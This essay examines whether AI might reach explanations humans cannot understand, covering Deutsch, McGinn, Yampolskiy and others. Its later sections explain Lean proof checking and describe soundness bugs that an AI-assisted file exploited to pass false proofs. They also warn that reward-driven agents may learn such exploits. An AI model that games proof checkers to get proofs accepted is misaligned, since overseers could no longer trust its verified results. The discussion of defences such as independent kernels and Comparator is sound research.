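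A comment in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, another LessWrong discussion, makes a similar point with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many of his critics reply that the person doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, instructions and notes does. Neither view supports the simple version of Deutsch's argument, because the woman's following instructions isn't enough for understanding if Searle is right, and if his critics are right, the system she belongs to understands the proof but she does not.

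Simulating something is easily confused with understanding it. Quanta Magazine (2015) explains that under Deutsch's principle a universal computer could simulate a supernova or the formation of a black hole, and adds that with a complete understanding of the machine "you'd understand all physical processes", at least in a sense. But an engineer can know everything about how a computer works without having any idea why stars explode.

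People can also understand things that they cannot compute. A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion mentions the Ackermann function, which takes two inputs and grows extremely fast. When the first input is 1, the function adds 2 to the second. At 2 it roughly doubles the second input, at 3 it roughly raises 2 to the power of the second input, and at 4 it builds towers of powers. Each stage repeats the operation of the stage before. This pattern is fairly easy to grasp, even though the value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits and nobody could ever write out the value for 5 and 5. Deutsch made a related point to Patel about functions that no computer can evaluate. If a law of physics contained such a function, physicists could write it as f(x) and study its properties, though they would lose some ability to make predictions.

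### From computing to explaining

Deutsch's defenders reply that he never equated understanding with tracing steps. One of them, alanf on LessWrong, points out that Deutsch discusses possible levels of universality between AI and a universal explainer, which Deutsch would have no reason to do if he thought every universal computer was already a universal explainer. On this reading, the woman would have to build the explanation herself, by guessing what the symbols meant and looking for mistakes in her guesses until she could use the ideas.

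This seems to be the correct reading, since Deutsch told Patel that half of his argument concerns hardware and half software. It also means that Turing's result covers only the hardware half. The result guarantees that the woman can run any program with pencil and paper, but not that the program already running in her brain can arrive at every explanation.

Deutsch has several reasons for thinking that humans can understand anything that can be explained. In his 2019 essay he infers from Popper's account of knowledge that all thinking beings must create explanations in fundamentally the same way, by conjecture and criticism. But two minds can use the same method and differ in what they can reach with it. The paramecium Campbell describes also works by trial and error, but it will never try an idea from number theory, because such ideas are not among the things it can vary.

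Another reason is what Deutsch calls a jump to universality, in which a small change to a limited system produces one with no upper limit. For example, Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, whereas ten digits and the rule that a digit's value depends on its place are enough to write every whole number. Deutsch thinks something similar happened in the evolution of the human mind. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in the LessWrong discussion, he says he knows of no plausible argument that the attributes of a person come at different levels or can arise separately, so he "tentatively" assumes that they do not.

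The assumption may be right, but the example of numerals also shows how it could fail. Place notation is universal for whole numbers, but no finite string of digits gives √2 exactly, so people had to add another symbol. Likewise, a mind could understand every explanation of a very broad kind but none outside it, and it might seem universal to whoever has it.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond the capacity of human brains. Deutsch argues that this is a bad explanation. If Rees means that brains lack speed or memory, Deutsch replies that computers can make up the difference. If Rees means a limit that no amount of hardware could overcome, Deutsch considers the idea an appeal to the supernatural, no better than explaining the seasons with the myth of Persephone.

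This reply works against anyone who uses human limits to explain a particular puzzle. "We are not clever enough to see why" would fit any puzzle, so it is as easy to vary as the Demeter story. But Rees's speculation does not imply that the world has no explanation. A theory that only extraterrestrials could grasp might be testable and very hard to vary, and it would involve nothing supernatural. Deutsch has given people a good reason to keep looking for explanations, but he has not proved that they will be able to understand every one.

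In the interview, Deutsch argued that anyone who claims human understanding has a limit should give an argument for it, as mathematicians do when they show that some propositions are undecidable. He acknowledged that his own view is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it. It is reasonable to ask for an argument, but the lack of one leaves the question open. A commenter on LessWrong observes that if there were something humans could not think of, they could not check for it by thinking of it, and would at most notice that they were confused.

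Patel said that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey and cannot do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked Deutsch whether these people could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless their brains were damaged. He attributed the differences between people to what they know, what they want and the culture they live in. He said his friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, whereas some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and soon spoke languages they had never expected to need.

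These examples show that people sometimes fail to learn things they are able to learn. They also show a weakness in Deutsch's position by his own standard. Whenever someone fails to understand an explanation, a defender of the position can say that the person lacked the time, background or interest. That is often true, but the defender could say it about every failure, whatever the facts were.

The gap between computing and explaining also matters to researchers who study the insides of neural networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a position called explanatory optimism. Its weak form is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligence whose knowledge falls within some class of explanatory complexity. The paper draws on Deutsch to describe a hoped-for theory in which some intelligences can understand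 any other of an equivalent class. Turing could prove that his machine was universal because he had first defined what it was universal for. The paper leaves to future work both what a class of explanatory complexity would look like and how to prove that a mind is universal for it.

### Limits of memory and speed

Even if people's software makes them universal explainers, they still have finite memories and short lives. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion objects that a truly universal machine needs infinite memory, so quantitative limits restrict which theories people can entertain. Deutsch's 1985 model of a universal computer does have infinite memory, although each computation uses only a finite part of it.

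Another commenter answers that people don't need infinite memory as long as they can make more when they need it. Deutsch makes the same point with a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues for the opposite conclusion. It expects people to fail in practice to comprehend some explanations from superintelligent systems, though it grants that with infinite time they could in theory. It compares people with simple machines that have a fixed number of internal states and so fail at tasks that more complex machines can do. A machine with ten states, for example, can keep count of at most nine open brackets, so it cannot check whether the brackets match in every formula. But if the same machine has a notepad for its tally, it can check formulas of any depth.

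A notepad helps less with understanding than with counting, because seeing why a result holds requires a person to bring the relevant ideas together in her head. People partly overcome this limit by grouping many details under one concept. A number theorist can think about a tower of fields as a single object, without recalling how to construct each field in it. Better concepts can therefore make an explanation easier to grasp, but nothing guarantees that every explanation can be compressed enough for a human to understand.

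An explanation could have a million parts, with every part affecting every other in its own way. No part is difficult, but there are about 500 billion pairs. Someone who spent one second on each pair would need almost 16,000 years, and would have forgotten most of them by the end. She might be able to store them all on paper and look up any pair. But she probably still wouldn't understand the explanation, since she could answer questions about a part and have no idea how the whole works.

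### Augmented people

Deutsch answers that technology can improve people as well as machines. If engineers build a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he told Patel, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He also considered whether some concepts need special hardware. Suppose somebody was born without the part of the brain that enables mathematical insight. That part exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it and give her the insight she had lacked.

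*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* objects that this shifts the definitions, because radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence. What that intelligence could understand would not show what humans can understand. A commenter on LessWrong accepts that a gradually augmented version of himself might come to understand anything. But he doubts that this future self could explain it to him as he is now, just as he could not explain to his kindergarten self what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, implies for semiconductors.

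The kindergarten example also partly supports Deutsch. The child grew up to understand the mathematics, and we would ordinarily say that the same person had learned it. Few people would say that a mathematician who uses paper or a hearing aid has stopped being human. Augmentation comes in degrees, and there may be no exact point at which the learner becomes someone else.

The kind of enhancement matters more than the amount. If a woman gains memory and speed but still uses her own concepts and ways of criticising ideas, it is natural to say that she understands the result. If surgeons connect an artificial mind to her brain and it does all the explaining, she may understand no more than she did when she ran the language model by hand. The test is still whether she can restate the explanation and apply it to new cases.

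Deutsch's view of apes shows why adding memory or speed to a mind must be distinguished from changing its program. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone changed its neurons in enough detail. If changes that large counted as augmentation, apes could understand quantum theory too, and we would learn very little about any creature from being told that it could understand something once augmented. Deutsch could reply that rewriting the ape's program creates a new person, while giving a human more memory does not. That reply is sound if humans lack only memory and speed, which is true only if they are already universal explainers. Appealing to augmentation therefore answers the objection about memory and speed but cannot show that the human program is universal.

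### What the argument would exclude

If Deutsch's argument succeeds, no explanation is "beyond comprehension" in the strongest sense, that no human mind could understand it even in principle. However, the argument depends on his conjecture about the human mind, which neither Turing's mathematics nor the physics of computation establishes.

A narrower conclusion does not depend on the conjecture. A person with unlimited paper and time could perform any computation that an artificial mind running on a computer could perform. The machine's greater computing power therefore does not establish that humans have fixed limits, and anyone who thinks they do has to argue that there are concepts people cannot form.

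The argument allows for many explanations that are out of practical reach. Deutsch's conclusion makes an exception for speed and memory, and the technology that is supposed to equalise them does not yet exist for human brains. The explanation with a million interacting parts could be beyond everyone now alive even if he is right about everything else. The argument also does not imply that people will soon understand what they don't understand yet. Deutsch told Patel that having unlimited horizons "does not guarantee that we will get anywhere".

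Deutsch's argument also applies only to what can be explained. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* treats an AI's decisions as conjectures about whole numbers and explanations as proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation because some conjectures have no proof. Even if the comparison holds, the machine would have no explanation of those decisions either, so it would not be understanding something that people cannot. A machine might still establish that something is true when neither it nor anyone else can say why, and Deutsch's argument does not imply that people will find a reason.

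## The argument that human minds have limits an artificial mind might pass

In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn argued that human minds cannot form the concept that would explain how a brain produces consciousness.

### McGinn's cognitive closure

McGinn defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property or understand that theory. Closure depends on the kind of mind. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons are real and not miraculous.

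McGinn asks readers to imagine a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as David Hume thought human ideas were. It could watch water boil and wonder why, but it could never think of molecules, because it has never perceived one. McGinn thinks humans can likewise ask about consciousness but cannot form the answer.

McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why it is conscious, and considers how people might find that property. They can learn what a pain is like by introspection, but not how the pain depends on neurons. They can also examine the brain with their senses, which present objects in space. McGinn asks readers to imagine a perceptible feature of the brain that would explain why it is conscious, and he doubts that they can.

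Scientists also infer things that nobody can perceive. McGinn answers that they form concepts of such things by extending what they perceive, as when someone arrives at the idea of a molecule by thinking of a very small object. He adds that physical data require only physical explanations. We don't see consciousness when we look at a brain, so in his view explaining what we see there will never lead to P.

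That last step is doubtful, because neuroscientists don't rely only on what they see in a brain. They can ask a volunteer in a scanner to report when the picture she sees changes from a face to a house, and compare her reports with the scan. Her reports then provide data about her consciousness. McGinn could reply that nobody can explain why the reports match the scans. Nobody has so far, but he himself calls a long history of failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

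McGinn leaves open whether any mind could find P. He calls a problem *relatively* closed if some other kind of mind could solve it and *absolutely* closed if none could, and says he would not be surprised if this one were absolutely closed. He also denies that greater intelligence would be enough. Our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still fail if they still formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. A mind that succeeded might have to think about brains in the way people think about numbers. So if he is right, a machine would have to form concepts differently from the way people do to pass this human limit, rather than just being faster or larger.

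### Boundedness, problems and mysteries

McGinn took the general idea of closure from Jerry Fodor and Noam Chomsky. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that every mind has some built-in structure, which restricts what it can represent. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, quote his conclusion that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Fodor called this condition epistemic boundedness, and he thought the idea of an unbounded mind was incoherent. He needed no evidence about human brains in particular, because his claim covers every finite mind. It would cover artificial minds too, though their limits might differ from ours.

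Fodor is probably right that any structure excludes something, but what it excludes may not matter. Turing's universal machine has a fixed table of rules, yet it can run every program, and no other computer can compute the functions it cannot. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may resemble adding machines, while people, with their language and tools, resemble universal computers. This is only an analogy, but it shows that anyone who argues that the mind's structure puts some explanations beyond it must say what that structure is.

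Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they are not. His main evidence comes from language. He argues that a child learns to speak quickly from scattered examples because she is born expecting a certain kind of grammar, and that these expectations would make it harder for her to learn a language with a very different grammar. He thinks people also have a "science-forming faculty", which makes some theories easy to think of and others impossible. He compares people with rats, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. According to McGinn, Chomsky suggested that the causes of human behaviour might be a mystery to humans in this sense.

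The comparison with language also suggests that people can get around the limit by studying. No child grows up speaking a programming language, but adults learn them by studying their rules. A limit on what people pick up without effort therefore does not necessarily limit what they can work out.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds and Davidson's reply

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues that there could be truths humans can't conceive of, and his argument doesn't depend on any theory of how human minds work. People whose minds never develop beyond a nine-year-old's can think and talk about much of the world, but they cannot understand general relativity. If everyone were like this, relativity would still be true, although nobody could conceive of it. Similarly, there could be beings who know things we can't conceive of, and those things would still be true if the beings did not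 exist.

Nagel argues from the ordinary differences between people and from the realist view that facts don't depend on anyone's ability to think of them. This makes a good case that there could be facts beyond human comprehension, but it doesn't show how many there are or what they concern.

Donald Davidson had attacked this kind of claim in 1974, in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme". He argued that a set of concepts comes with a language, so concepts wholly alien to ours would belong to a language that was largely true but impossible for us to translate. But our understanding of truth depends on translation. We can say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, because we can put its meaning in our own words. If we could not translate any of a creature's sounds, we could not say what would make them true, and we would have no reason to call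 them a language.

On Davidson's view, if an AI printed pages of symbols that nobody could translate, people would have no reason to call them a theory. Nagel replies that an inhabitant of his imagined world might suspect that there are truths nobody there can grasp. The inhabitant would be right, but Davidson's argument implies that he would be talking nonsense.

This is a good reply to anyone who uses Davidson's argument to show that such truths are impossible. The argument is more useful as a reason to ask for evidence. If the AI used its symbols to predict earthquakes to the day, people would have a good reason to think that the symbols represented something about the Earth, even if they couldn't translate any of them. Without such successes, people couldn't tell whether the symbols expressed a geology they couldn't understand or meant nothing at all.

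### The chimpanzee and quantum theory

Martin Rees suggests that there may be aspects of reality that human brains can't understand, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory. He calls this a hunch in *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits* (Confluence). He expects people to reach such a limit first when studying very complex systems, such as their own brains, and suggests that the mathematics of space and time may also prove too hard. He added in the New Statesman (2010) that computers might make discoveries by "brute force". A Gizmodo article makes the same comparison with a chimpanzee, and adds that questions beyond human brains may still be answered one day, since humans may not be the last stage of evolution.

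In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the science journalist John Horgan defends Rees against Deutsch's charge that claiming such limits exist is an appeal to the supernatural. Horgan thinks Rees is more scientific than Deutsch because, according to biology, natural selection designed humans to reproduce, not to understand black holes. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Boudry and colleagues quote, similarly argues that it would have been wasteful for natural selection to give our ancestors the brainpower to understand the whole universe when they could reproduce without it.

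These considerations make a limit unsurprising, but they don't show where it is. Human minds did not evolve to prove theorems about number fields, yet people prove them. The comparison with chimpanzees is also doubtful, because people can at least state the questions that baffle them, whereas nobody can even explain to a chimpanzee what quantum theory is about. Still, a mind might be able to state a question but not answer it, like McGinn's Humean mind.

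Horgan thinks quantum mechanics may already show a human limit. He says physicists accept it because its predictions are extremely accurate, although it makes little sense to them. Deutsch says it makes perfect sense if one accepts the many-worlds interpretation, in which a particle takes every available path, each in a different universe. Horgan replies that very few physicists agree, and asks whether something can be an explanation if almost nobody else finds it compelling. Popularity is a poor test of an explanation, since Copernicus had few followers at first. But Horgan is right that people can use a theory with great success for a century and still disagree about what it means.

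### Unaided and aided minds

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that a theory can be true and in use without making intuitive sense to anyone. They distinguish representational closure, the inability to produce the true theory of something, from psychological closure, the inability to grasp that theory intuitively. McGinn argues for representational closure, but they think his evidence, such as the feeling that one's head is spinning, bears only on psychological closure.

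Boudry and colleagues illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Nobody can picture one the way they can picture a cube, but its properties are easy to work out. Sliding a square at right angles to itself makes a cube, and sliding a cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners at the start and 8 at the end, so the tesseract has 16. The tesseract also has 32 edges, with 12 from the cube at the start, 12 from the cube at the end, and 8 traced by the cube's corners as it moves.

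Somebody who follows this argument can restate it, extend it to five dimensions, where it gives 32 corners and 80 edges, and say what would change if the starting figure were different. By the standard used for Euler's primes, she understands the tesseract even though she can't picture it. The kind of bafflement McGinn and Horgan describe may therefore be a failure of imagination rather than understanding.

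Boudry and colleagues also distinguish a bare brain from one aided by writing, mathematics, instruments and other people. They imagine that alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago might have reported that human brains had evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects, and so would never understand curved space-time. Human brains have not changed much since, but physicists now work with curved space-time every day. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should show that no combination of aids could help solve it, including aids not yet invented. No one could meet that demand, so the failure to meet it is only weak evidence against permanent mysteries.

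Vlerick and Boudry also allow for "scientific progress that leaves behind human comprehension", in which people have an accurate theory that nobody can grasp. They don't consider this an obstacle to science. But if people lacked more than a mental picture of the theory, it would be knowledge beyond human comprehension, and an AI might well create it.

The aids they describe include computers and collaborators. They point out that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though the scientific community does. Each part of that discovery has a human who understands it. If one of the collaborators is an AI, the group could understand something even though no human in it understands the essential part. An optimist would then have to say whether the AI is helping people to understand or is understanding in their place.

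### Yampolskiy's argument from compression

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that no human could completely understand a 100 per cent accurate explanation of certain decisions made by an advanced AI.

He gives the example of a neural network that decides mortgage applications from a hundred facts about each applicant. A full account of its decision would list all hundred facts and every weight in the network, which would tell the applicant nothing useful. She could follow an explanation that gave only the two most important facts, but it would leave out the other 98 that contributed.

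Yampolskiy then compares explaining a decision with compressing a computer file. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision. Some files can't be compressed without loss. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code. Most long strings can barely be compressed, and with any method, fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten or more digits. Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no explanation that is both short and complete.

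The mathematics is correct, but it counts all possible strings, most of which look random. A trained network, by contrast, works because it has found regularities in its data, and regularities make compression possible. Some of its decisions may still be incompressible, but the counting argument can't show that any particular decision is.

Explaining one decision also doesn't require reproducing the whole model. Suppose a simple lending program adds up points for 100 facts about an applicant and refuses anyone with a total below zero. One applicant loses 30 points for her debts and missed payments, and the other 98 facts could add at most 20. Her debts and missed payments fully explain the refusal, because the program would have refused her whatever the other facts were. In a large network the facts may interact so much that no such short explanation exists, but someone would have to show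 this for the network in question.

Yampolskiy's standard is also stricter than the one people apply to their own understanding. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons, although that explanation leaves out clouds, oceans and the exact temperature in any given city. If understanding required a completely accurate account, nobody would understand the seasons.

The compression argument applies to machines as well as people. Yampolskiy says that another AI would face the same problem, and that a system might not understand how it makes its own decisions. To argue for a human limit that an AI could pass, he needs his separate claim that superintelligent systems will be too clever for us. He predicts a barrier at concepts that would require an IQ above 250, because no person has ever scored so high. But IQ compares people with one another, and no test links such a score to any concept.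 On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, a score that about one person in 10²³ would reach.

A shorter version, Mind Matters' *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI*, gives a more plausible reason, which is that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory while a machine might hold a trillion. This difference could put many explanations out of practical reach, such as one with a million interacting parts, but it is no reason to think those explanations contain a concept humans can't form.

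### Wolpert's questions about what we cannot imagine

Wolpert (2022), a physicist and computer scientist, considers limits that people would not notice. A paramecium can't answer questions about physics, or even conceive of a question. Wolpert asks whether there is something as far beyond questions and answers as they are beyond a paramecium. In an excerpt from the Santa Fe Institute, he gives the example of his dog, which can fetch a ball but presumably can't imagine that people made its food can out of rock. Since every other species seems to have limits it can't conceive of, Wolpert suspects humans do too.

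He also sees a possible sign of the limit in mathematics. Human languages consist of finite strings of symbols, and so do all the proofs that mathematicians write. Reality may happen to suit that format, or mathematicians may use it only because human minds communicate that way.

One can put all finite strings in an endless list, ordered by length and then alphabetically, but Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every real number. Most real numbers therefore have no description in any human language. People can still understand real numbers in general. Anyone can see, for example, that the square of a real number is never negative. Wolpert worries that there are things for which even such general statements are unavailable, but nobody can produce an example of one.

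According to the Santa Fe Institute, he ends a related essay by suggesting that people might escape their limits through contact with aliens or by building a "hyper-computer". An ordinary computer would not escape this limit, because it also works with finite strings, and a language model even writes in human language. If finite strings limit human thought, they limit present AI systems in the same way.

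### Whether training on human writing passes on human limits

Language models might share other human limits, because they learn from what people have written. If no human can form a certain concept, no text uses it, and a model that learns to predict text gets no examples of it. For example, a language model would probably learn to think about consciousness as people do, because all the text about consciousness it learns from was written by people who depend on perception and introspection. It may therefore not be the different kind of mind McGinn describes, even though it does not form its concepts by looking at brains or by introspecting as people do.

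Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (2023). With a computer, someone can multiply two very large primes in an instant and publish the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, and for large enough numbers nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. No model predicts perfectly, but the example shows that the goal of training is not limited to matching the writers' ability. Human writing also includes measurements, gene sequences and records of games, which contain patterns that the people who recorded them never noticed.

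Developers also train models on scores that don't depend on human opinion. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol shows that such a score can lead a system away from what people would do, even if it began by learning from them. If a model is scored on whether the proof checker Lean accepts its proofs, the model can do well with ideas that no mathematician would find natural. Long training of this kind might lead it to concepts very unlike ours.

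The unit distance proof used concepts that number theorists already had, which fits the view that present models still rely largely on human concepts. But the evidence is a biased sample, because companies announce results that experts can check and follow, while an idea that nobody could understand would be more likely to be mistaken for a failure. Learning from human writing probably gives a model human concepts to start with. Nothing known about training prevents it from developing others, but nobody has yet identified a concept that a machine has and people cannot form.

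### Telling a permanent limit from a temporary one

If somebody found a candidate, people would need to know whether their failure to understand it was permanent. A long record of failure would not prove that, as the case of Euler's primes shows.

A proof that humans can't form some concept would be better evidence. Mathematicians can prove that no machine of a certain kind will ever do a certain task because they have a complete description of the machine. Psychologists have no such description of how humans form concepts. Even if they had one, they would need to specify a concept that lies outside it, which seems to require having the concept. People know that rats can't learn a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers partly because they know what a prime number is. Nobody has a concept that humans can't learn, but an artificial mind might.

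The best evidence of a limit in human minds would be a failed attempt to teach people a theory. The evidence of such a limit in chimpanzees is fairly strong because humans have spent decades trying to teach them language, with very limited results. Suppose an AI used a theory to make successful predictions and taught people many other difficult ideas, but failed to teach them this theory by any method it tried, while AI systems of quite different designs learned it easily. The predictions would be evidence that the theory was not gibberish, and the other lessons would be evidence that the AI was a competent teacher. A limit in human minds would then be the most likely explanation, though a better notation or another teaching method might still work.

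Boudry and colleagues think that reaching a limit will be more like entering a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last, than hitting a wall. There may be no idea that everyone fails to learn, but a growing number that hardly anyone has time to learn. A temporary limit can also become permanent. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) notes that people may have to solve some problems to preserve the conditions that let them work on problems at all, so they may never solve a problem that takes too long.

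The teaching experiment is also difficult because it may take a long time. If the imagined anthropologists had tried to teach general relativity 40,000 years ago, they would have failed with every adult they met, because their pupils had no writing, algebra or geometry. They would have had to teach these, perhaps over several generations, before they could conclude anything about human minds from a failure to learn relativity.

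## Knowing that something is true without understanding why

Even if people could not learn a machine's theory, they might still confirm that its results are correct. The clearest cases are in mathematics, where a computer can check an argument that nobody has read.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Claude wrote the proof's 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. That is about 100,000 lines for each of the 129 pages of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, partly because Claude also had to prove background results that Wiles could cite. Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so number theorists already understood why the theorem is true. The Lean proof made them more certain of it, but they learned little from it that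 was new. If there had been no human proof to follow, they would have been certain that the theorem is true without understanding much about why.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

In Lean, every proof has a type, a label that states what it proves. A proof that all multiples of 4 are even is a function that takes a number and a proof that this number is a multiple of 4, and returns a proof that the number is even. Given 12 and a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4, it returns a proof of type "12 is even". If someone gives it 14 with the same proof about 12, Lean reports an error, because that proof doesn't have the type "14 is a multiple of 4".

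A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, uses fixed rules to work out the type of a finished proof and then compares that type with the theorem. The rest of Lean helps people write proofs, for instance by searching for missing steps. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, nobody has to trust that software, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces. For the same reason, nobody has to trust the mathematician or language model that wrote the proof.

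If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and the libraries it uses. People still have to check that those definitions and axioms are the right ones. Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, or leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", which Lean records as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to print the axioms a theorem depends on and check that they include only Lean's three standard ones.

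They also have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. Someone who forgot this could easily state a different theorem from the one they intended. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) writes that people who don't know Lean don't know what they have formalised. This risk was small for Fermat's theorem, because Lean's mathematics library already contained a statement of it, and Anthropic used a program called Comparator to confirm that Claude had proved that statement.

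### Bugs and independent kernels

The kernel can have bugs like any other program. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) uses the term "soundness bug" for a bug that lets someone prove a false statement. A single soundness bug is enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with the help of AI, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that starting with any positive whole number, repeatedly halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, eventually leads to 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the file exploited a gap in Lean's kernel, which failed to check one part of certain definitions. The file did not contain a real exception to the conjecture.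 Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

An independent kernel is a good defence against such gaps, because two programmers who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. Lean's main independent kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. It checked the part that the official kernel had skipped. But a version from a week earlier had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's file got past both kernels by exploiting both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

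Checking proofs with a second kernel protects well against accidental faults. It protects less well against an agent searching for anything both kernels will accept, because the agent may find the rare faulty proof that passes both.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) lists three more ways to prove a falsehood, all found by Daniel Selsam at OpenAI using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs, so the two kernels did share a bug. A third checker, lean4lean, probably did not have that bug, but it did have the one that Kumar's file exploited. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as derived from the official kernel and therefore not really independent.

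All these exploits need deliberately constructed input, so a person who writes a proof in good faith is very unlikely to stumble on one. The Lean manual still sensibly puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same class as malicious ones, because an agent rewarded for getting proofs accepted may learn to exploit a bug even if nobody intended it to. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests AI systems on formal versions of mathematical conjectures, guards against this by running the agent on one isolated system and checking its proof with Comparator on another. Comparator accepts the proof only if it proves exactly the required statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes a fresh check by the kernel. But the kernel can still be wrong, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that the July bug worked even against Comparator.

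*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) concludes from such failures that formal checking only moves the problem. It cites the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a corrupted compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) can insert a back door that nobody will find by reading the source code. By this reasoning, a user of Lean has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system, and the language model that wrote the proof. The user does not have to trust the language model, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of how the model found it. The paper is right in principle about the other three, but a corrupted compiler would go unnoticed only if kernels in several programming languages accepted the same false proof.

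Human refereeing, the alternative to formal checking, can also fail. Wiles announced his proof in June 1993, and a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap two months later. Lean has the advantage that anyone can recheck a proof after a kernel bug is fixed, and a correct proof should still pass.

Some doubt also remains about the logic itself, because even a perfect kernel would accept false theorems if Lean's axioms contradicted one another. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers used on that proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. However, Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that a checker accepts nothing false must assume something beyond the logic being checked. Lean's logic is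 closely related to the standard axioms of set theory, and mathematicians have found no contradiction in those axioms in a century of use. A misstated theorem is therefore a much more likely source of error.

### Convincing someone without giving a reason

Someone who studies a Lean proof could in principle discover why the theorem is true. Complexity theorists have found proofs that don't make even this possible. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover answers a weaker verifier's random questions. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson then gave an example about graphs, which are networks of points and lines.

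Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can produce the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles each have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point. They are not isomorphic, because the ring is connected while no line joins the two triangles. A person could also check this by trying all 720 ways to match the points. For graphs with a thousand points, the number of ways has 2,568 digits, and there may be no obvious difference to look for.

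Suppose a machine claims that two large graphs, A and B, are not isomorphic, and a woman wants to check. She can do it as follows:

1. She tosses a coin in secret to choose A or B.
2. She renames the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the machine.
3. The machine tells her which graph she started from.

If the machine's claim is true, her scrambled graph is isomorphic to only one of the two, and a powerful enough machine can always identify which. If the claim is false, the scrambled graph is equally likely to have come from A or B, so the machine can only guess, and it is right half the time. A false claim therefore passes k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which for 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

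The woman ends up with very strong evidence that the graphs differ but no idea how they differ. In each round the machine only tells her the result of her own coin toss, which she already knew. She could have written the whole exchange by herself, tossing the coins and filling in the right answers, so it can't contain any information about how the machine knows. (If she cheats and sends some other graph, she might learn which of the two it matches, but more elaborate versions of the protocol prevent this.)

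The exchange also gives nobody else reason to believe the claim, because someone reading a record of it couldn't tell whether the coin tosses had been secret. Popper's example of knowledge without a knower, a printed book of logarithms, doesn't have this problem because anyone can recalculate the figures.

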